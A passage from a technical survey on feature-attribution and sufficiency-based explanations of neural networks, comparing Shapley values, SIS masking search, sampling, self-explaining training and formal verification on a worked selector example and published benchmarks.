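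For the selector at s = a = b = 1, with all eight inputs equally likely, the calculation for s is as follows.

| Already revealed | Average before s | Average after s | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| b | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The total is 0. The same calculation gives 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/6 = 3/8 for a and 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 for b. The three values add up to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/2.

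This result is strange for the program that tests s first, because s determines the path but gets no credit, while b gets some even though the program never reads it. The values fit the program that compares a with b first much better, but only by coincidence, because two programs that compute the same function must get the same values.

The 0 for s is also easy to misread. A feature that never changes v(S) gets a Shapley value of 0, but, as *Null importance* (2026) stresses, a feature with a value of 0 may still change v(S). Here, contributions of opposite sign cancel, and whether they do depends on the choice of probabilities. If the inputs are independent, and s, a and b equal 1 with probabilities r, p and q, the value of s is (1 − r)(p − q)/2. This is 0 in our example because a and b are equally likely to be 1. If b were 1 only a quarter of the time, s would get 1/16, even with the same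 selector and input.

When inputs depend on each other, one must also choose how to average over the unknown ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes *observational* averages, in which the known features affect the probabilities of the others, from *interventional* ones, in which they don't. If a and b are always equal, the interventional values for s, a and b are still 0, 3/8 and 1/8. The observational values are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, since knowing either a or b then determines the output.

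### The dispute over Shapley values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* started a long-running argument by comparing exact Shapley values with formal relevance. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) continue it in *Explainability is NOT a Game* with a small decision tree on four yes/no features. When all four are 0, the only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}. Feature 1 is irrelevant because it is not in that set, yet it has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, about 0.17. The other three features each get about −0.12.

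To see how often this happens, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features on all 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,544 decisions.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in absolute value | 61.72% | 105,184 |
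| A relevant feature has a value of 0 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The percentages make the problem sound more common than it is, because they count a function even if the problem arises on only one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10% of decisions and ranks first in about 0.16%. The survey also gives every possible function equal weight, and most of them look nothing like a trained model. Still, it shows that the mismatch isn't confined to a few contrived examples.

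The selector has two of these problems. At s = a = b = 1, s is relevant but gets a score of 0. At s = a = 1 and b = 0, b is irrelevant but gets a score of −1/8.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even simpler example, a model with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 or −1/2, depending on feature 2. For the input where both features are 1, feature 1 guarantees the output, and feature 2 can't change it unless feature 1 changes too. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

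*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that Shapley values can give irrelevant variables nonzero importance, and that Verdinelli and Wasserman criticised them on statistical and conceptual grounds. These Shapley values divide up a model's predictive performance rather than a single output, so relevance here has a different meaning from relevance based on sufficient sets.

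The usual argument for Shapley values is that only they satisfy a certain set of axioms. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) lists four: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, the scores of a sum of games are the sums of the scores, and a feature that never changes v gets 0. But the axioms don't specify which v to use, and each v gives different scores.

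Another defence is that the scores measure something different. As *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains, they divide among the features the change in a prediction from when no feature values are known to when all are known. On this reading, −1/8 is a sensible score for b = 0 in the selector. Learning b = 0 before we know s makes an output of 1 less likely. Once we know that s = 1, b is irrelevant, but the score averages over both orders of learning b and s.

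This defence seems right as far as it goes, and much of the dispute is about what "influence" means. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an influential 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. That is true if the phrase means a dummy input, but the examples refute it if the phrase means an input that is formally irrelevant to this particular decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses the second meaning and argues that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction. People who use the scores to decide which inputs to alter or ignore need the guarantee in this second sense, and Shapley values based on average outputs don't provide it.

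Some defenders appeal to experience instead. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP, the most widely used tool for estimating these scores, but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness". The paper behind SHAP had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that depend on SHAP.

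### Repairs

*The Explanation Game* (2025) and related critiques keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a simpler v(S), which is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Its score is 0 exactly when it is formally irrelevant. The numbers assigned to the classes no longer matter, so the method also works for classes such as "cat" and "dog" that have no natural order.

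Here are both versions for the selector.

| Input (s, a, b) | Score | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 111 | Sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 110 | Average output | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 110 | Sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The repair removes both problems. But at s = a = b = 1 it gives s and b the same score, because either one forms a sufficient set with a. The equal scores are a fair description of the function, but they don't show which of the two inputs a program read.

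The new scores resemble measures of voting power, in which a voter matters if they turn losing coalitions into winning ones. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) mentions related proposals, including work by Biradar and colleagues that tries several voting-power indices as measures of feature importance.

The sufficiency-based scores are still hard to calculate. Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact values, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it also uses a weaker test for sufficiency, which a set passes if no example in a finite sample contradicts it. A set can therefore pass even if some values of the omitted inputs would change the answer.

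Létoffé and colleagues compared the top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.00 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. On mux6, a larger selector in which two inputs choose among four others, it was about 0.7. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools is too strong given the results for trees. Low overlap also doesn't show which tool is right, especially for the digit classifier, where nuSHAP relies on the weaker test and a reduced sample.

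## How are minimal sufficient inputs found by masking?

Masking tests sufficiency with only one way of filling in the omitted features, whereas a strict test covers every possible way. We replace each omitted feature with a stand-in value, such as its average over the training data, run the model once and check whether the decision stays the same. This works on any model we can query, even if we can't see its weights.

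Carter and colleagues use this test in their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). The user chooses a score, such as the probability that a network assigns to a class, and a threshold τ. A set S counts as sufficient if the score is at least τ when everything outside S is masked:

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau.$$

### Masking one feature at a time

Testing every set this way would still take 2ᵖ model calls for p features, so SIS uses a greedy search with three steps.

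1. **Backward selection.** Start with the full input. Try masking each remaining feature on its own, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. **Rebuilding.** Start from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored features are the sufficient set.
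3. **Repeating.** Mask that set for good and search again among the other features. Stop when the features that are left no longer reach τ together.

The result is a collection of sufficient sets with no features in common. (The published pseudocode leaves the last set out of the collection, which looks like an off-by-one slip, because the paper's own Proposition 2 would then fail.)

We can run the search on the ReLU selector from earlier, relu(a + s − 1) + relu(b − s), at s = a = b = 1. We use a mask value of 0.5, the average of a yes/no feature that is 1 half the time, and a threshold of 0.6.

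| Features left unmasked | Network's input (s, a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| s, a, b | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1 |
| s, a | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| s, b | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| s | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

In the first round, masking a would lower the output to 0.5, while masking s or b would leave it at 1, so s and b tie. If the search masks s, masking either a or b then lowers the output to 0.5. Rebuilding has to restore both, so the answer is {a, b}. If the search masks b first, the answer is likewise {s, a}. A program will break the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as taking the feature listed first, so the order of the columns in a spreadsheet could determine whether the explanation includes the switch.

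Repeating the search doesn't recover the other set, {s, a}. Once the search has masked {a, b}, only s is left, and it gives 0.5, so the search stops. The two sets share a, and a collection can't contain overlapping sets. Carter and colleagues impose this rule to keep the computation manageable and the number of sets small.

The collection also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.6, any single feature passes, and the collection becomes {s}, {a} and {b}, none of which is sufficient in the strict sense.

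### What the two propositions guarantee

Proposition 1 in the paper by Carter and colleagues guarantees that no set in the collection stays sufficient if we mask one more of its features. Backward selection always masks the feature whose removal lowers the score least, so if masking that feature takes the score below τ, masking any other would too. A dummy input therefore never appears in the collection, because masking it would not lower the score.

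The proposition also guarantees that the set is the smallest sufficient one the search found while masking. This guarantee is worth little if the search stops when the score first drops below τ. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 if an odd number of its three yes/no features are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all three are 1 and the mask is 0, the output is 1 with three features unmasked, 0 with two, 1 with one and 0 with none. A search that stopped at the first failure would return all three features, but SIS masks everything before rebuilding the set, so it returns just one.

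Carter and colleagues found the same kind of dip in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For one image of a 9, the probability of "9" fell below the threshold of 0.7, then recovered as the search masked more pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have given a much larger set than SIS returned, although the network's confidence was almost the same on both (0.700 and 0.704).

Even a complete sweep can miss a smaller set, because it tests only the sets along one route. Suppose the score is 1 with features 1, 2 and 3 unmasked, 0.5 with features 2 and 3, and 0.4 with either of the other pairs. Feature 1 alone gives 1, and every other set gives 0. From the full set, the search moves to features 2 and 3, so it never tries feature 1 alone. With a threshold of 0.6, it returns all three features. Proposition 1 still holds, since removing any one feature lowers the score below the threshold,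 but removing both 2 and 3 would keep the score at 1. Carter and colleagues describe the guarantee as an approximate form of minimality.

Proposition 2 guarantees that masking the whole collection brings the score below τ, unless the collection already contains every feature. Sufficient sets can still remain outside the collection, although Carter and colleagues conclude that there are none. For the odd-number function, SIS returns one feature, say the first, and then tests the other two together. They give 0, so the search stops, even though either of them alone gives 1.

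Carter and colleagues also infer that the collection must contain the observed values responsible for the decision. Whether it does depends on what "responsible" means. When SIS returns {a, b} for the selector, the collection omits s, even though s = 1 is why the a-unit supplies the output and the b-unit supplies nothing.

For some simple functions, the search finds the sets we would want. Suppose the score is the highest of several sub-scores. Each sub-score depends on its own group of features and needs the whole group to reach τ. If the groups don't overlap, SIS returns each one as a separate set. If the score is the lowest of the sub-scores, SIS returns all the groups combined into one set.

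Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with a single fixed mask. For n features and any ε above 0, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest. Returning the entire input already comes within a factor of n, so an efficient search can guarantee almost nothing useful about size in the worst case. A greedy search may still do well on the networks people actually train.

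### The cost, and a faster version

With p features, the first round of backward selection takes p model calls, the next takes p − 1, and so on, so a full sweep takes p(p + 1)/2 calls. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, that is 307,720 calls. The calls within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once. But a 299-by-299-pixel photograph has 89,401 features, so a sweep would take about four billion calls.

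*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced Batched Gradient SIS for images of this size. The method represents the mask as a list of numbers, one per pixel, with 0 for visible and 1 for hidden. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to these numbers, which estimates for every pixel at once how the score would change if we hid it. The algorithm hides the 100 pixels whose removal is estimated to keep the score highest, recomputes the gradient and repeats until it has hidden the whole image. Rebuilding restores the pixels in the same blocks of 100. A sweep takes about 900 gradient computations, and a batch of 32 photographs takes one or two minutes.

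The resulting set always passes the masked test, because the algorithm runs the network on it before returning it. But it may be larger than the set the original search would find, because a few pixels from the last block of 100 might have been enough to bring the score up to τ. Proposition 1 therefore no longer applies.

On the selector, the gradient breaks the tie even if we mask one feature at a time. Only the a-unit is active at s = a = b = 1, so the output has a slope of 1 in s, 1 in a and 0 in b (with the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at 0). The search masks b first and returns {s, a}, which happens to match the active unit. But the search relies on a bad estimate. Based on the slope in s, moving s from 1 to 0.5 should halve the output, but the output stays at 1.

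Ties also affect real networks. In a ResNet20 network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the pixels that survived longest in backward selection were concentrated along the bottom border of the images. Carter and colleagues (2020) suspected that the tie-breaking rule was the cause, so they added a tiny amount of random noise to the scores and repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. With the noise added, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

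The gradient version, run on the same dataset, tended to select pixels near the edges. Carter and colleagues point out that both searches return valid sufficient sets, so both maps accurately show what is sufficient. But the maps also partly reflect the search procedure, so we can't read them as maps of the pixels the network relies on.

### Three kinds of stand-in

So far, every omitted feature has been set to one fixed value. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill them in: a fixed baseline, random samples from a distribution, and the worst values within an allowed range.

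**A fixed baseline** needs the least computation, since checking a set takes one model call. Carter and colleagues used the average value. In their tests on reviews, sampling changed predictions by roughly the same amount, but it takes longer and gives different results from run to run. They advise against zeros, which affected predictions more than the average did and so seemed to carry more information.

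A baseline is easiest to defend when the data already have a marker for missing values. DNA sequences use the letter N for a base that the laboratory couldn't read, and Carter and colleagues masked bases with the standard numerical code for N. They tested 422 networks that predict whether a given protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The sets SIS found were closer to the known binding patterns than the bases rival methods selected. The language model BERT is trained with a special token that hides words, so that token is a natural choice of mask.

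The selector has no such neutral value for s. If we use 0 as the mask and keep only b, the output is 1, because s = 0 makes the network return b. Masking s with 0 therefore puts the switch in one of its two positions instead of removing it. If we use 1 as the mask, the fully masked input is identical to the original, so it passes the threshold before the search has restored anything, and SIS returns no set. Carter and colleagues intend this behaviour for what they call default decisions, which the model would make even for an average input.

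**Random samples** avoid dependence on a single value. We fill in the omitted features many times and measure how often the decision survives. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define this for yes/no features. They call a set S *δ-relevant* if

$$P\big(f(y)=f(x)\;\big|\;y_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta,$$

where each omitted feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, also looks for features that preserve the prediction with high probability. For text, its software can replace the omitted words with similar ones.

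Wäldchen and colleagues show that finding a small δ-relevant set is hard for two separate reasons. There are many candidate sets, and calculating the exact probability for even one of them requires counting completions. Sampling mostly solves the counting problem, except when the true probability is very close to δ. It doesn't reduce the number of candidates, and approximating the size of the smallest set remains NP-hard.

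Under the strict definition, a set is sufficient only if the decision holds even for **worst-case values** of the omitted features. An adversarial attack can search for such values with little compute, using gradients to push the omitted features towards values that change the decision. The set is insufficient if the attack succeeds, but if it fails, values that change the decision may still exist, and only a verifier can rule them out.

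For the selector at s = a = b = 1, the tests give different verdicts on the smaller sets.

| Features kept | Output with mask 0.5 | Output with mask 0 | Probability of output 1 | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| s | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| s, b | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| s, a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
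| s, a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we require a probability of at least 0.7, {a} and {b} are each sufficient on their own. If we require 0.8, we need {s, a} or {a, b}. At 0.5, we don't need to keep anything.

### When keeping more makes a set worse

Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient in the strict sense, but it can when sufficiency is defined by probability. Keeping b alone preserves the selector's answer with probability 3/4. If s is 0, the output is b, which is 1. If s is 1, the output is a, which is 1 with probability 1/2. Keeping s as well fixes it at its true value of 1, so the output is always a and the probability of preserving the answer falls to 1/2.

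Fixed baselines have the same problem. With a mask of 0, {b} gives 1 and {s, b} gives 0. This also happened in a trained network, where the score for the image of a 9 recovered as the search masked more pixels.

*MiSS*, a method for point clouds, tests sufficiency by sampling. It divides the cloud into regions, fills in the omitted ones with patches from a bank of realistic examples, and keeps sampling until a statistical bound shows whether the success rate is above or below the threshold. If the bound is still inconclusive after a maximum number of samples, MiSS compares the observed rate with the threshold instead.

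*MiSS* assumes that every set containing a sufficient set is also sufficient. Under this assumption, a sufficient set is minimal if removing any one region makes it insufficient. The search also saves time by skipping all subsets of any set that fails. The paper notes that if the assumption is false, the removal test shows only that no region can be removed on its own.

Discarding the subsets of a rejected set then becomes risky as well. The three-input selector wouldn't expose the problem, because *MiSS* starts by testing every region individually and would therefore test {b}. But suppose we replace b with two features, b₁ and b₂, and the selector returns 1 for s = 0 only if both are 1. When all the features are 1, {b₁, b₂} preserves the answer with probability 3/4, but {s, b₁, b₂} preserves it with probability 1/2. With a threshold of 0.7, a search that tests the larger set first will reject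 it and discard {b₁, b₂} untested. *MiSS* can test larger sets first because it skips sizes that look unpromising. It later returns to the skipped sizes, but not to sets it has already discarded.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A more general objection is that masking produces inputs, such as a photograph with 95% of its pixels replaced by grey, that are unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to constrain what a network does with such an input, so the result may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary ones. Hase, Xie and Bansal made this objection in 2021. Bassan and colleagues cite their work as finding that the resulting sets often don't match human intuition. They add that searching for the smallest possible set may make the problem worse, because the search tests many unusual inputs.

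A mismatch with intuition is weak evidence by itself, since a network may really use features that people find odd. A stronger concern is that the result can depend on behaviour that never matters in practice. For example, the selector network f and its earlier counterpart g, which compares a with b first, give the same output on every yes/no input. But if we keep s = 1 and mask a and b with 0.5, f outputs 0.5, while all three terms of g are 0. At a threshold of 0.5, {s} is therefore sufficient for f but not for g.

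Sampling from 0 and 1 avoids this discrepancy because every completion is a legitimate input. In most real data, though, features depend on each other, so filling them in independently can produce combinations that never occur, such as a sentence of random words. *MiSS* uses a bank of realistic patches to keep the completions plausible, but patches that are realistic on their own can still form an unrealistic object together.

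### Training a network to output its own sufficient set

Another response is to make masked inputs familiar by including them in training. Hase and others had already done this for language models, but they chose the masked words arbitrarily. Bassan and colleagues argue that arbitrary masking can hide words the model needs and so reduce its accuracy. In their method, *sufficient subset training*, the network learns to choose which features to keep.

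The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction. The other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed sufficient set. During training, each input goes through the network twice, first in full and then with everything outside the proposed set masked. Training minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

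The term L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the full input. L_faith penalises the network if its prediction on the masked input differs from its prediction on the full one. L_card penalises large sets by adding up the scores of all the features. Bassan and colleagues fix λ at 1 and adjust ξ to trade size against faithfulness.

They trained versions with each of the three kinds of stand-in. For the worst-case version on images, they used an attack that could change each omitted pixel by at most 0.12. The table compares this version with SIS and Anchors, which they applied to ordinary networks. "Kept" is the average share of the input in the set, and "faithful" is the share of test images for which the attack failed to change the prediction.

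| Method | MNIST digits: kept | Faithful | CIFAR-10: kept | Faithful | ImageNet: kept | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% |

The trained network's clearest advantage is speed. It produces its set along with its prediction in a fraction of a millisecond, while SIS took an average of 4 seconds per digit and more than 4 minutes per ImageNet photograph. It does better than both SIS and Anchors on faithfulness and set size only on the digits. On CIFAR-10, its sets are about 15 times as large as those from SIS. On ImageNet, Anchors is more faithful, but its sets are much larger.

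The comparison also favours the new method, because Bassan and colleagues trained it against the same kind of attack that they used to score all three. A high score may also depend little on which pixels are chosen. On the digits, a fourth method that kept 40% of the image scored 97.56%, slightly less than SIS, which kept 2.35%. This suggests that changes of up to 0.12 rarely alter the prediction, whichever pixels we keep. As with the selector in a small neighbourhood, even an empty set might often pass the test.

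The choice of stand-in made a large difference on the digits.

| Stand-in used in training | Kept | Faithful under the same stand-in | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| Random samples | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| All zeros | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |

Bassan and colleagues suggest that a fixed baseline does worst because it pushes the network towards unfamiliar inputs, so training hasn't entirely removed the original problem. With the worst-case stand-in, accuracy fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. A lighter penalty on large or unfaithful sets can restore the accuracy but makes the explanations worse.

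Bassan and colleagues trained versions of BERT to judge film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. Faithfulness ranged from 95% to 98%, but the sets were large. With the masking token as the baseline, they contained 29% of the words in a review and 39% of those in a sentence pair. With random words, they contained 50% and 54%. Bassan and colleagues highlight that Anchors, when it substitutes similar words, was faithful for only 23% of reviews under the masking token. SIS is a more informative comparison, because it was almost as faithful as the trained network (97.9% against 98.1%) and used fewer of the words (23% against 29%).

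The figures near 50% are somewhat suspect. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the penalty on size almost to zero in a digit experiment, the sets settled at half the image. They attribute this to the network's random starting values, which put about half the features above the cut-off of 0.5. If the same happens with text, the size of some of the large sets may largely reflect those starting values.

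A more basic limitation is that the method can't explain a network that already exists, because it produces a new one with different weights and possibly different reasons for its decisions. The extra pass also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and attacks add to this. The sets the network proposes aren't guaranteed to be sufficient either. On ImageNet, about one in five failed under attack.

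The network also processes the whole input before it chooses the set. Training rewards any choice that leads to the same prediction on the second pass, including one that uses the selected pixels as a code for the prediction. With random samples, the sets for the digits average about five pixels out of 784, too few to show the shape of a digit. Those pixels may carry real evidence, or the network may have learned to pick certain pixels for certain digits and then recognise them as a signal. A high faithfulness score is compatible with both explanations. Zheng and colleagues raised the same worry about models that select words and then predict from them.

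## Can sufficiency be proved for a real network?

Sufficiency can be proved for fairly small networks, usually for small changes to the omitted inputs. The proof comes from a *verifier*, a program that either proves that a network has some property for every input in a region or finds an input there that violates it. Unlike masking or sampling, a verifier covers all the allowed completions, including the infinitely many values that a continuous feature can take.

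To check a set S, we fix its features at their observed values and let every other feature move by at most some distance ε. We then ask the verifier for an input z that meets three conditions:

$$z_i = x_i \text{ for } i\in S,\qquad |z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for } i\notin S,\qquad f(z)\ne f(x).$$

If the verifier finds an input z within distance ε that matches the original input on S but gets a different class, S is insufficient. If it proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient within distance ε. Distance here is the maximum norm, which limits how far each feature can change but lets all the features outside S change at once. For a network with several classes, the verifier has to show that the original class keeps a higher score than each of the others.

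### How a verifier reaches a proof

The simplest method is to work out the range of values that each unit can take. Consider the ReLU selector again, relu(a + s − 1) + relu(b − s), with inputs between 0 and 1 and a decision of 1 when the score is above 0.5. At s = a = b = 1, suppose we keep {s, a} fixed and let b vary from 0 to 1. The first unit outputs 1. In the second unit, b − s lies between −1 and 0, so the unit outputs 0. The score is therefore always 1, which proves that {s, a} is sufficient.

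The same method fails for {a, b}. As s varies from 0 to 1, each unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The lower bound is below 0.5, although the true score is always 1. The calculation allows both units to be 0 at once, which would require s to be both 0 and 1.

One remedy is to split the input region, here by dividing the range of s into quarters. If s lies between 0 and 0.25, the a-unit outputs at least 0 and the b-unit at least 0.75, so the score is at least 0.75. The other three quarters give the same bound, which completes the proof. Splitting the range into halves is not quite enough, because the bound is then exactly 0.5. Another remedy is to split on whether each unit is active. With a = b = 1, the a-unit can have a negative total only if s is below 0, and the b-unit only if s is above 1. Neither is possible, so the only remaining case is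 that both units are active, where the score is a + b − 1 = 1.

Modern verifiers use branch and bound, which combines calculated ranges with splitting into cases. The omitted switch changes which of the selector's two units is active, so the verifier has to check both cases, and a large network may have far too many such cases to check.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that a verifier can determine exactly whether a set of inputs is sufficient if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Many tools save time by calculating only a range that contains every possible output but may be wider than necessary. Such a tool may fail to certify a sufficient set, though it never certifies an insufficient one.

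### Removing features one at a time

A verifier checks a set that we give it. To find a minimal set, most methods use a loop known as remove-and-verify.

1. Start with S containing every feature.
2. Take the next feature in some fixed order and ask the verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Stop when every feature has had one turn.

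One pass is enough, because if we couldn't remove a feature when S was large, we can't remove it later, when S is smaller and more of the input is free to vary. An image with 784 pixels therefore needs 784 checks. If the verifier times out on a check, the loop has to keep the feature. The final set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

The result depends on the order in which the loop tries to remove features. For the selector with ε = 1, trying s before b gives {a, b}, and trying b before s gives {s, a}. The order can also affect the size of the set. Suppose a function outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1 or if all of the other m features are 1, and the input is all ones. If the loop tries feature 1 first, it removes that feature and then has to keep all the others. If it tries feature 1 last, it removes all the others and keeps only feature 1. Both sets are minimal, but the first is m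 times as large as the second.

Bassan and colleagues compared pixel orders on the same network, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and kept the guarantee the same each time. When the loop started with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, it kept an average of 153 pixels. It kept 176 when the order was based on Shapley values and 231 when it went through the image in its stored order.

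### What epsilon decides

We can see the effect of ε by calculating the selector's lowest possible score for every set we might keep at s = a = b = 1.

| Features kept | Lowest score, ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| s | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| s, b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| s, a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ε = 0.2, every score in the table is above 0.5, so the empty set is sufficient. At ε = 0.4, the empty set is no longer sufficient, but any single feature is. At ε = 1, only the two familiar pairs and the full set are sufficient. With nothing kept, the lowest score is 1 − 2ε, which falls to the threshold at ε = 0.25. With one feature kept, the lowest score is 1 − ε, which reaches the threshold at ε = 0.5.

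A proof at ε = 0.4 is correct, but we can't extend it to larger changes. For example, it certifies that {b} alone is sufficient because neither s nor a can fall below 0.6. If both could fall to 0.5, the score would drop to 0.5.

Trained networks are just as sensitive to this choice. Bassan and colleagues explained the same kind of digit image at six values of ε.

| ε | Average pixels kept, out of 784 | Average time |
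|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 53 s |
| 0.008 | 88 | 63 s |
| 0.009 | 119 | 82 s |
| 0.010 | 153 | 95 s |
| 0.011 | 187 | 102 s |
| 0.012 | 219 | 110 s |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.007 is slightly less than two of the 255 steps between black and white, and 0.012 is about three. This small increase in ε made the average explanation almost four times as large. The size also varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 96 pixels at the smallest ε.

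The choice of ε therefore affects what we can infer about the omitted pixels. In one picture of a traffic sign, Bassan and colleagues could remove the pixels of the surrounding red circle early on, and they comment that the circle "does not seem to be very important". But ε was 0.01, so the proof covers only barely visible changes to those pixels, and the network might well change its answer if the circle were blue.

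Refaeli and colleagues explained predictions of heart disease from 13 features. With a small ε, which let each continuous measurement move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average explanation contained 29% of the features. They then repeated the experiment, letting each continuous measurement take any value within the range of the training data, and the average rose to 61%.

One patient's explanation from the first version consists of five categorical features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of part of the ECG, and a thalassemia result. It omits continuous measurements such as maximum heart rate, but these could vary so little that omitting them may have been safe even if larger changes would change the prediction.

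### Why a smallest set is harder to find

Even checking whether one set of features is sufficient is hard in the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Remove-and-verify has to solve one such problem for each feature.

To check a fixed set of features, we only have to decide whether *all* completions give the same answer. To find a smallest set, we also have to decide whether *there is* a set of at most k features that passes this check. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the combined question is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for all".

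Even a verifier that checked each set instantly wouldn't solve the problem, because we might still have to run it on exponentially many sets, unless the levels of the hierarchy coincide, which most researchers doubt. For a 784-pixel image, remove-and-verify needs 784 checks, but there are about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels alone.

This is a worst-case result, but Refaeli and colleagues had difficulty in practice even with very few features. They tested sets of features in order of size on small networks, allowing about an hour for each input. The search finished for every input on two datasets with 8 features. With 13 features, it finished for 14 of 61 patients, and with 20 features, it finished for none of 200 loan applicants. A search based on change sets and hitting sets finished for 8 of the patients and 23 of the applicants.

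### Making each check cheaper

For general networks, most work has therefore aimed at minimal sets rather than smallest ones. VeriX, an influential early method that Wu, Wu and Barrett published in 2023, runs remove-and-verify starting with the least sensitive features. One test used TaxiNet, a network that helps guide aircraft on the ground from camera images. TaxiNet outputs a number rather than a class, so a set counts as sufficient if the output stays within a chosen tolerance. For the largest of three versions of the network, VeriX took 8,815 seconds, or almost two and a half hours.

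Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds for the same architecture, with an average of 699 pixels kept. They got this speed by running most of the checks on a smaller network, a technique called *abstraction and refinement*. They also used a different verifier and possibly different hardware, which affects the comparison.

The method removes hidden units that behave alike and replaces their contribution to the next layer with a range that covers everything they could have contributed. The smaller network therefore outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If every output in that range gives the same label, the original network must give that label too.

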